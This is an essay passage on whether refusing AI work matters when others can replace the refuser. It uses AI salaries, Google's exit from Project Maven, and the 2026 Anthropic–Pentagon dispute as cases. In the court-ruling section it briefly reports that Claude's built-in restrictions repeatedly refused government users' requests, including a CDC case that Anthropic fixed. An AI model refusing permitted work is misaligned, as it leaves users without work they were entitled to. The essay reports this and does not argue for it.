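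A departure that stopped a project would be better evidence that a worker is hard to replace than any salary, but clear cases are hard to find. Reports from China mostly describe knowledge moving between companies. In one year, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main AI models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 and, according to 智能涌现, helped ByteDance make a quick breakthrough in models that work with images and video as well as text. A researcher who resigns because a project is dangerous and then joins a rival may slow one company and speed up another.

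Rivalry also makes large offers a poor measure of how much a refusal would slow AI. A company may bid according to what it would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. Suppose a star would earn a company $10 million more than the runner-up, and the company would lose another $40 million in sales if a rival hired her. It would pay up to $50 million extra to get her. But if she left AI altogether, the company would lose only the $10 million, a fifth of what it would pay to keep her from a rival.

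Pay also depends on how much money the companies competing for researchers have. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and AI chips, and even a very large salary is small by comparison. If that spending falls, researchers' pay may fall too, even though they will be no easier to replace.

### Ordinary engineers

Pay drops quickly below the top. AI scientists and team leaders in China averaged 132,796 yuan a month (about $18,500) in early 2026, while algorithm researchers, the next best-paid group, averaged 74,441 yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026). Companies still compete for people well below research leads. In Israel, AI researchers can earn up to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). In autumn 2026, when the start-up Serval was trying to fill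 100 posts, it offered engineers a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday, and offered $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026).

People who use the replaceability argument often point to the number of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects this because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. That inference is reasonable for the companies as a whole, but pay for a few stars reveals little about how hard an ordinary post is to fill. The number of applicants isn't much better evidence, because it doesn't show how many of them could do the job. Data on how long posts stay open and how far below their first choice companies have to go would be more useful, but companies rarely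 publish it.

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, which should make engineers who mainly write code easier to replace. According to 虎嗅网, programming will become inexpensive, general-purpose work, and programmers will move from the largest companies to smaller ones and to traditional industries. A military contractor could presumably fill its posts with some of these programmers without paying much of a premium.

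Serval's bonuses suggest that engineers haven't become plentiful yet. The kind of engineer companies want is also changing. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese companies competed in 2023 mainly for researchers who could build foundation models, but now also want people who understand a business and can fit AI agents into its work. As a result, experienced workers over 35, whom technology companies used to lay off first, have become more valuable. An engineer who knows how an army chooses targets may therefore be hard to replace even if an AI system could write all her code.

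### Safety specialists

80,000 Hours says that some safety and information-security jobs at frontier AI companies can be very hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, a detailed understanding of the risks, and sometimes many years of experience. It gives no figures for vacancies or pay.

Salaries would be an especially poor guide to this shortage if people accept less pay for work they believe does good, because a safety job could then pay less than a capabilities job even when fewer people could fill it. The evidence that people do accept less is mixed. Workers in Burbano's study asked for less pay when the employer was responsible, but in the second market that Schneider and colleagues ran, jobs that did good paid about the same as neutral ones.

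If the safety researcher expects to make the company's models safer, a shortage gives him a stronger reason to accept the job, because the post might otherwise stay empty. If he thinks the company mainly wants safety staff to reassure the public, the shortage makes his refusal a bigger problem for the company.

His pay could also make it harder to leave later. 80,000 Hours says that pay packages at these companies often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees stay longer than they think they should. If his doubts grow after he joins, he may still stay because he can't afford to give up shares he hasn't yet received, and the company wouldn't have to replace him.

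## When a company refuses military work: Project Maven and the 2026 Anthropic dispute

Salaries are only indirect evidence of how hard someone is to replace. When a whole company publicly turns down a customer, outsiders can sometimes watch the replacement happen. Google turned down the Pentagon in 2018, and Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms in 2026. In each case, one can ask who took over the work, how quickly, how well, on what terms, and what the buyer lost.

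The answers test the company's version of the replaceability argument, which workers sometimes borrow.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning, because it was collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, as a subcontractor, supplied software for recognising objects in the footage. Few people knew this until Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

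Google gave up mostly future income. Its sales staff expected the work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails reported by The Intercept.

Because Google served out its contract, the Pentagon had nine months to look for other suppliers, and it found several. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that Anduril, a young defence company, was working on Maven. In December Business Insider reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, had taken over from Google. Forbes reported in 2021 that Microsoft and Amazon had also received Maven work, worth about $50 million between them. Even Google didn't leave completely. According to another email The Intercept obtained, the contractor taking over would run some of its workload on Google's ordinary cloud service.

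Google's refusal did not keep AI out of targeting. Maven later grew from labelling video into a system that combines drone footage with satellite images and other data and suggests targets to commanders. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the military had used it to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. That May, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

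It's harder to tell whether the replacements did the work as well as Google would have. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Google's engineers might have built a more accurate system by then. That might have spared some bystanders, or commanders might have trusted the system sooner and ordered more strikes. So even proof that the replacements did worse work wouldn't show whether Google's refusal saved lives.

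In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles, less than seven years after making it.

### Microsoft's argument for staying

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. Microsoft kept its bid in, and later that month its president, Brad Smith, explained why in *Technology and the US military*. He wrote that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, including Microsoft's. He accepted that AI weapons raise serious ethical questions, but thought that elected governments should answer them and that a company that left the market would have less influence on the answers. Microsoft employees who objected to a military project could ask to move to other work.

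Smith's argument assumes that Microsoft is hard to replace. If a rival could supply equally good technology, the armed forces would lose nothing when Microsoft left. He didn't argue that someone else would do the work anyway, which would have undermined his case. But his offer to let employees move to other teams makes individual objectors easy to replace, because the company can fill their vacancies from its own staff. Moving spares an objector's conscience and does little to hinder the project.

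The argument about influence is hard to test. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for its use of AI. People who favour engagement can credit the companies that kept working with the military, while people who favour refusal can credit the protest at Google, which had made the subject embarrassing. Either way, the influence had faded by January 2026, when the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum with a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he ordered that every contract for AI services allow the department "any lawful use" of them.

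### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the department was about this clause. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed these agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person's control.

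In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

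Anthropic's refusal was much narrower than Google's. The company was willing to continue nearly all of its existing military work. It objected to two uses, and the department had not said it was planning either one.

Hegseth answered with a version of the replaceability argument. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", none of whom had raised such concerns. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened Anthropic with one of two contradictory penalties if it didn't give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national security requires. The department would have no need to compel Anthropic if other vendors were equally good.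 Perhaps Hegseth was bluffing, but the threat suggests that he expected to lose something if Claude went.

Anthropic did not give in. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the department and others that depended on them six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

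### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that same day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), OpenAI explains that it had previously stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI had been happy to let Anthropic carry the burden. This is a displacement chain between companies. OpenAI could leave classified work alone while Anthropic did it, and it took Anthropic's place when the department drove Anthropic out.

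The two companies describe their limits in almost the same words, but their terms differ more. OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among its "red lines" and adds a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with exclusions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
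| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The most important difference is the wording on weapons. Anthropic excluded autonomous warfare whether or not it was legal. OpenAI's published clause applies only where law, regulation or the department's own policy already requires human control. The policy it cites, a directive from January 2023, regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The published passage dates the directive but not the requirement for human control, so readers can't confirm OpenAI's account of the full contract from that passage alone.

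OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model, which the department can use only through the cloud. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection, but less of one for a system that chooses targets on a distant server and sends them to the weapon.

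Within three days, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added to their terms a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The new terms are a considerable improvement, but the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's stated worries was that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

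OpenAI has the better terms for enforcement. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its exclusions. OpenAI runs the system itself and has kept full discretion over the filters, which it can update. It says its agreement therefore has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei disagreed, calling the arrangement "safety theater" in a staff memo that the news site The Information obtained. Both companies were defending their own decisions. Judging by the published text, Anthropic's exclusions were stricter, but OpenAI's are easier to enforce. Which protects people better depends on whether the department is more likely to reinterpret the rules or to break them.

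OpenAI's terms also make the department's explanation harder to accept. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't do either to a model it had already delivered. The department still signed with OpenAI, which runs its model in the cloud behind its own filters and so presumably could do both.

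### How long the Pentagon kept Claude

The department's contract with OpenAI did not put OpenAI's model into the systems where Claude was running. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. He also extended the ban to contractors.

Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label. He emailed Amodei a new draft that day and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He would have had little reason to keep negotiating if OpenAI had already replaced Claude in every way that mattered.

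Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the President's order and Hegseth's measures, but left the department free to switch to other AI providers. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an April opinion piece, says the government was reportedly complying, so its employees and contractors could still use Claude.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a newer model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the NSA had begun using it, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a danger to national security. A slightly worse chatbot may be good enough for many office tasks, but the agencies evidently didn't think they had a substitute for Mythos.

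It isn't clear when, or whether, the last Pentagon office stopped using Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of one of the lawsuits, reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after applying the label. But the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her injunction. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 3 September, two days after the original deadline for removal, a senior Pentagon official responded to comments by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, by insisting that the blacklist still stood.

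Meanwhile the department added suppliers, reaching agreements with the eight companies on 1 May, nine weeks after the break with Anthropic. One of them was Google, which had once left Maven over drone footage and was now helping to replace Anthropic. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every contract of this kind, so the eight presumably accepted some form of it. Whether any of them also won limits like OpenAI's matters, because a department with eight suppliers can give a sensitive task to the one with the loosest terms.

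The change was expensive for other companies. The Industry Trade Associations (2026), which represent government contractors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic that described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships, and companies that had to re-engineer products built with Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

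Most of these costs came from the way the government retaliated. If the department had let the contract lapse and accepted Amodei's help with the transition, contractors with no military business would not have had to re-engineer anything. The total therefore overstates the cost of replacing Claude.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The results conflict.

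Lin gave her final ruling in San Francisco on 27 August. She struck down the label under the older law, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage by adversaries. She also ruled against the President's ban on Anthropic across the federal government and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government won on some points, including whether the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but it could not use a law against sabotage to punish a critic.

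The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered the other label (case No. 26-1049), which rested on a 2018 supply chain security law. In April the court refused to suspend the label while the case went on, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

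Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her point is important for any company thinking of refusing military work. Unlike a saboteur, who hides what he is doing, Anthropic told the department in advance exactly what it would not allow.

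The courts' accounts of the facts can both be true, though their conclusions are harder to reconcile. Lin found that nobody at Anthropic could interfere with a model the department was already running. The majority in Washington worried that a model might stop by itself because of how Anthropic trained it, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger that a military operation might fail as a result. But the best-documented case of refused requests that Lin discusses involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

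After both rulings, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by mid-November.

The outcome will affect how replaceable the next company is. If a supplier that refuses a clause loses only that contract, some companies will refuse, and the department will have fewer to choose from. If the government can also drive away the supplier's other customers, refusing could threaten the whole business, and competitors that share the supplier's objections will be more likely to sign. The penalty would then be part of the reason Hegseth's "many other vendors" are willing.

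### Did refusing change anything?

Both disputes offer evidence that refusing is futile. OpenAI signed on the day the department dropped Anthropic, and nine weeks later the department had agreements with eight companies. Maven became much larger after Google left. Neither refusal appears to have caused much interruption, because both companies kept supplying the military while it looked for someone else. Google had nine months left on its contract, and the department gave itself six months to phase out Claude. A long handover is considerate to the customer, and soldiers may depend on it, but it prevents most of the delay that a refusal could cause.

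But one has to be careful about what OpenAI replaced. It took over classified work that Anthropic had been willing to continue. The two uses that Anthropic refused are ones that OpenAI says it refuses too. If OpenAI's limits hold, nobody has been shown to have replaced Anthropic where its refusal mattered. If they don't hold, the refusal may well have been futile, because the department got from OpenAI what Anthropic wouldn't sell. Someone who defends OpenAI's agreement as equally safe therefore can't also cite it as proof that Anthropic's stand achieved nothing. (The other seven or eight suppliers might still provide what both companies refuse, which depends on terms that the public hasn't seen.)

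An instant replacement can also do less harm than the original. Suppose Claude would cause 10 units of harm a year if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses", and OpenAI's model causes 7 because of its extra conditions. Refusing then prevents 3 units a year, even though the replacement was certain and immediate. If OpenAI's terms made no difference, but its model did nothing in the field for two months and then matched Claude, refusing would prevent about 1.7 units only once, so the terms matter more than the speed if the arrangement lasts for years.

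Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influenced those terms. OpenAI compared its agreement with Anthropic's when presenting it, claimed the same two limits, and asked the department to offer the same conditions to every AI company. It said it hoped to calm the dispute. A company filling an ordinary vacancy would have had much less reason to publish its contract language. The amendment of 2 March also dealt with purchased data, which existing law covers weakly, and Anthropic had for weeks been complaining publicly about weak surveillance law.

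This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the better terms. OpenAI may have held the same views all along, and employees at OpenAI and Google were pressing for the same limits. The department might also have accepted such wording from any company that left "all lawful purposes" in place, since officials assured OpenAI that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the department cared about who decides, and agreed to limits that it thought the law already imposed.

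By February 2026 the old contract was no longer on offer, and Anthropic could have stayed only by giving up its exclusions. Others might still object that the refusal made things worse, because those exclusions had applied for two years to the most capable model on the military's classified systems, and looser wording now applies to its successors. Microsoft made the same argument in 2018, but without an actual loss to point to. The objection compares refusing with keeping the old contract, when the alternative was to remain a supplier without the exclusions. By refusing, Anthropic lost whatever influence it would have had in that position. That influence might have been worth something, since Anthropic would still have trained the models and advised on their use. But it couldn't see what the department did with Claude, and staying would have shown that its firmest limits were negotiable.

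The evidence for delay and higher cost is weaker. Michael's email and the interest in Mythos suggest that the department missed having Claude's abilities, but nobody has published a measure of how much worse the substitutes performed. The effect on Maven of losing Google can't be separated from the effects of better algorithms, bigger budgets and several wars.

Two cases are too few to establish how often a refusal succeeds, particularly as both became famous. When a company quietly declines a military contract, there is hardly any record of it. OpenAI declined classified work until February 2026, and few people noticed because Anthropic was doing that work. Both cases also involve the same customer, which has a huge budget and could choose among several rich technology companies. A small country's police force might not find another supplier if one refused. And some capable suppliers were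 willing in both cases, so we can't tell what the Pentagon would do if they all refused. It might pay more, accept the limits, build its own models, or use the Defense Production Act as Hegseth threatened.

These cases are an even worse guide to a single engineer's choice. The Pentagon replaced Google with companies that already had their own engineers, so Google's refusal opened few jobs for a worse person to fill. But an engineer at Palantir who declined to work on Maven would have left a vacancy.

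## Safety researchers at frontier AI companies: published arguments and expert surveys

Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, but it justifies building Claude with a version of the replaceability argument. The company writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and it calls its decision to develop AI "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

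A safety researcher with an offer from such a company has to judge whether this bet is sound. He also has to judge whether his joining would do any good, and he could answer yes to one question and no to the other.

### "Someone else will build it"

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying risks from AI, before he left to help Anthropic write the principles that Claude follows. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. He doesn't believe that medical or economic benefits justify developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while so little is known about making it safe. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may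 develop it instead.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether someone else would do the work. Carlsmith warns that the excuse has bad versions, such as wanting to be part of the action. He also says the problem has a clear solution in principle, which is for governments and companies to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to control it. He writes that in a wiser world, no company now trying to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, would be allowed to do so.

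He still doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. In a footnote, he considers the argument that because the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow. He replies that some developers talk as if they would continue whatever the others did. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so its choice doesn't indicate what theirs will be. The same problem arises with the patriotic engineers who would fill the targeting team after everyone else refused.

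This is a good reply to the claim that stopping alone would stop the race, but it doesn't show that Anthropic makes the race safer by taking part. It also depends on which rivals would refuse a joint slowdown, and that can change. In July 2026, Axios reported that Sam Altman had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. If Altman meant it, OpenAI is a poor example of a rival that would never slow down.

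Evidence is mixed on whether a careful company makes its rivals more careful. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set safety conditions for developing stronger models, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by someone who helped set out the original idea for such policies, says the rivals' versions are much less strict and that Anthropic has since loosened its own.

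In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), the campaigner Remmelt Ellen complains that people no longer judge Anthropic by its original justification of putting safety first and setting an example. He says the company has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling models to Amazon and the military. Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism. Some early investors apparently believed that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, and if it made and broke that commitment, he sees that as a reason to trust its other promises less. He also points out that Anthropic did at times hold back even though this hurt it.

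### Joining a company that may do more harm than good

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he pictures the AI industry without it. His footnotes explain that this picture can mislead because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be making a less careful company safer or advising a government, while others might be building models for a rival. Nobody can trace this displacement chain, which involves thousands of people.

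He therefore gives more weight to whether his own work there would do good than to the company's overall record. In the footnote on ethics and decision theory, he starts with a presumption against joining a harmful institution, because a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. He says a particular job may give reasons to join, but one has to examine the case and correct for bias. Even then, taking the job might be wrong for reasons other than its consequences. It might also be a bad policy for everyone who reasons similarly, or one he would have rejected before he knew what position he would be in.

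Carlsmith raises these last objections without working through them. He has a fairly strong intuition that at least some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and infers that "Anthropic does net harm" isn't enough to show that nobody should join. The inference is sound, and the example of Schindler's factories would also support it. But the intuition is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the people who come to mind are colleagues he admires, and a less exceptional reader can learn little from them about whether to join.

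He argues that his background suits him especially well to his job, not that somebody else would do it if he refused. Unlike Anthropic's justification, which depends on a rival taking its place, his depends on few people being able to replace him. He admits that the work might not matter much, since the worst disasters would probably come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, however good those are. He still thinks the instructions are worth improving, partly because a model may follow them in unexpected ways and partly because they affect how people can misuse it.

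One reader commented that the post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and later added that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith does answer that restraint mostly buys time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research. But he chose not to explain how he compared Anthropic with his other options, so nobody else can estimate his counterfactual impact.

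### The case against taking even a safety job

An engineer who justifies working at a frontier AI company by saying "better me than someone worse" makes three assumptions. She assumes that she is no better at capabilities work than her replacement, so the company's models won't become powerful any sooner because of her. She also assumes that she will make the models noticeably safer, and that she couldn't reduce the danger more by working somewhere else, for example on policy.

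Opponents of these jobs can accept the assumption about capabilities, though a researcher who relies on it has to hope that she isn't much better at the work than her replacement would be. They press harder on safety, where she needs to say how she will improve it, given that her employer will favour whatever helps the next product. Many people who take these jobs also assume that governments will never restrain AI companies, which is risky when the head of Anthropic is himself asking for legislation to slow the most dangerous work.

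Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, extends the objection to jobs that consist entirely of safety work. He gives four reasons. Engineers are making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world faster than anyone can invent general methods to contain them. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell them, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build new ones. Managers under competitive pressure can order safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do. Looking serious about safety also helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers, which Ellen calls safety-washing.

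His point about complexity counts against safety research anywhere, not only at companies. If no method can catch up, safety research will fail in universities too, and the right response is to stop AI development. His other reasons do apply specifically to companies, but how strongly they apply depends on the job. A researcher who tests whether outsiders can steal a model contributes less to its sales than one who makes it follow instructions.

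A commenter answered Ellen with the replaceability argument, saying that if a safety-minded researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it, and the safety-washing will continue almost as effectively. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because a company's beliefs depend on who works there.

Ellen had already told another questioner that he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join. If respectable employees do harm by making a company look trustworthy, it is better for someone less respectable to take the job. He also thought it misleading to consider one person's choice alone, because a whole community would reconsider if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the charity's review of such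 jobs, replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

### Why 80,000 Hours calls the argument weak

The first version of the review, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2023, was fairly encouraging. Hilton wrote that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many roles involving this work, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review, saying that events over the previous year had made it more worried about these companies.

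The August 2024 revision recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, including marketing, sales and human resources, unless readers trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

Besides high salaries and fast hiring, 80,000 Hours gives several other reasons to think the replaceability argument is weak. The next candidate is usually worse at the job, and a larger supply of talent means that more work gets done, as in the labour-market models. The charity also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. It adds that, according to common sense, someone who believes a job is harmful has a strong moral reason not to do it, even if the work would happen anyway.

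The claim about modelling is the least convincing of these. Leaving replaceability out of the calculation in effect assumes that the post would stay empty, which is seldom the best guess. It would be better to try a range of estimates for replaceability and see whether the decision changes. The moral reason needs no estimate, since it is the ordinary objection to complicity. The point about the next candidate supports the safety researcher's case for taking the job, though, because being offered a safety post suggests that the replacement would do less for safety.

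### What eleven experts advised

Before publishing its first review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It chose people it considered especially well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full.

The charity didn't tally the answers, and several don't fit a simple yes or no. On a rough reading, six of the experts favour taking at least some of these roles, four are opposed or sceptical, and one thinks you can tell little about whether a project is harmful from the word "capabilities". The supporters attach conditions. One would encourage a junior researcher to take a capabilities role to gain skills, provided he keeps friends who worry about AI. The same expert would discourage him from taking it to lobby for safety, because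 that works only for very senior people. Another thinks capabilities work is worthwhile for someone who can significantly increase trust between the major companies.

The opponents are much blunter. One compares AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of profit. Another says that speeding up capabilities hastens the destruction of everything, and that this outweighs any influence a worker might gain. The same expert adds that people who join weaken the cultural effect that conscientious people could have if they all refused.

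Only some of the experts discuss how much difference one worker makes. One notes that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so another researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, that person would bring each year's progress forward by about an hour and a half. This expert thinks the benefits to safety would be much larger. But the average understates the contribution of the people companies compete for. Another expert says that top researchers single-handedly produce much of the total progress. A third imagines an employee with an insight that brings artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, six months closer, and would want that employee to keep it secret from the company.

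The survey is a useful collection of arguments, but it can't show what most experts believe, because the charity deliberately picked people who disagreed and half of them didn't answer. The answers also date from 2023 or earlier, when the companies were smaller and their models much weaker. Anonymity may have made the respondents franker, but it stops readers from checking whether they work for an AI company or own shares in one. Ellen warned the charity in May 2023 about this problem with advice from researchers whom technology companies pay or fund.

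80,000 Hours ran two more surveys before the 2024 revision, but its review gives no numbers for either. The charity also discloses in the review that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Counting harm and good in the same way

The expert who compares one researcher with 6,000 others counts the harm as a tiny share of a large field's work and the good as a personal contribution. This can be legitimate because safety is a much smaller field, so one more person may matter more there. But it is a mistake to subtract what a replacement would do from the harm and not from the good.

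Suppose the safety researcher would add 1.0 unit each of capabilities progress and safety progress in the job, while his replacement would add 0.9 units of capabilities and 0.6 units of safety. If the company is certain to hire the replacement if he declines, he adds 0.1 units of capabilities and 0.4 units of safety by accepting.

Whether this is a good trade depends on *w*, the number of units of safety needed to make up for one unit of capabilities. His net effect is 0.4 − 0.1 × *w*, which is positive when *w* is below 4. The table compares this calculation with others.

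| What he subtracts | Net effect if *w* = 2 | Net effect if *w* = 6 | He should join if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 | −5.0 | 1 |
| The replacement's harm and good | +0.2 | −0.2 | 4 |
| Only the replacement's harm | +0.8 | +0.4 | 10 |
| Only the replacement's good | −1.6 | −5.6 | 0.4 |

If *w* is 2, accounting for replaceability correctly changes the verdict from refusing to accepting. If *w* is 6, he should refuse, but he will accept if he forgets that his replacement would have done some safety work. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting all the harm against him but counting in his favor only the safety work he does beyond what his replacement would have done.

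The researcher can consistently discount capabilities and safety work by different percentages. Here the replacement would do 90% of the capabilities work but only 60% of the safety work, and the researcher's case depends on that gap. He needs some evidence for it, such as a rare skill. If the replacement would also do 90% of the safety work, the researcher adds 0.1 units of each, and *w* has to be below 1, just as if nobody could replace him.

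The threshold of 4 also depends on the company being certain to fill the post. If there is a 10% chance that the post would stay empty, he adds 0.19 units of capabilities and 0.46 of safety, and the threshold drops to about 2.4. If the chance is 50%, it drops to about 1.3. Some safety jobs are hard to fill, so a researcher who argues that nobody else can do his job can't also assume that a replacement would certainly have caused the harm.

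His other options can matter as much. Suppose a non-profit has one vacancy, which will go to whichever of the two candidates the company doesn't hire. He would produce 0.8 units of safety there and the other candidate 0.5, and neither would advance capabilities. Together, the two would produce 1.5 units of safety if he joins the company and 1.4 if he goes to the non-profit. His advantage has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, and *w* again has to be below 1. So it matters that Carlsmith left out his comparison with other jobs.

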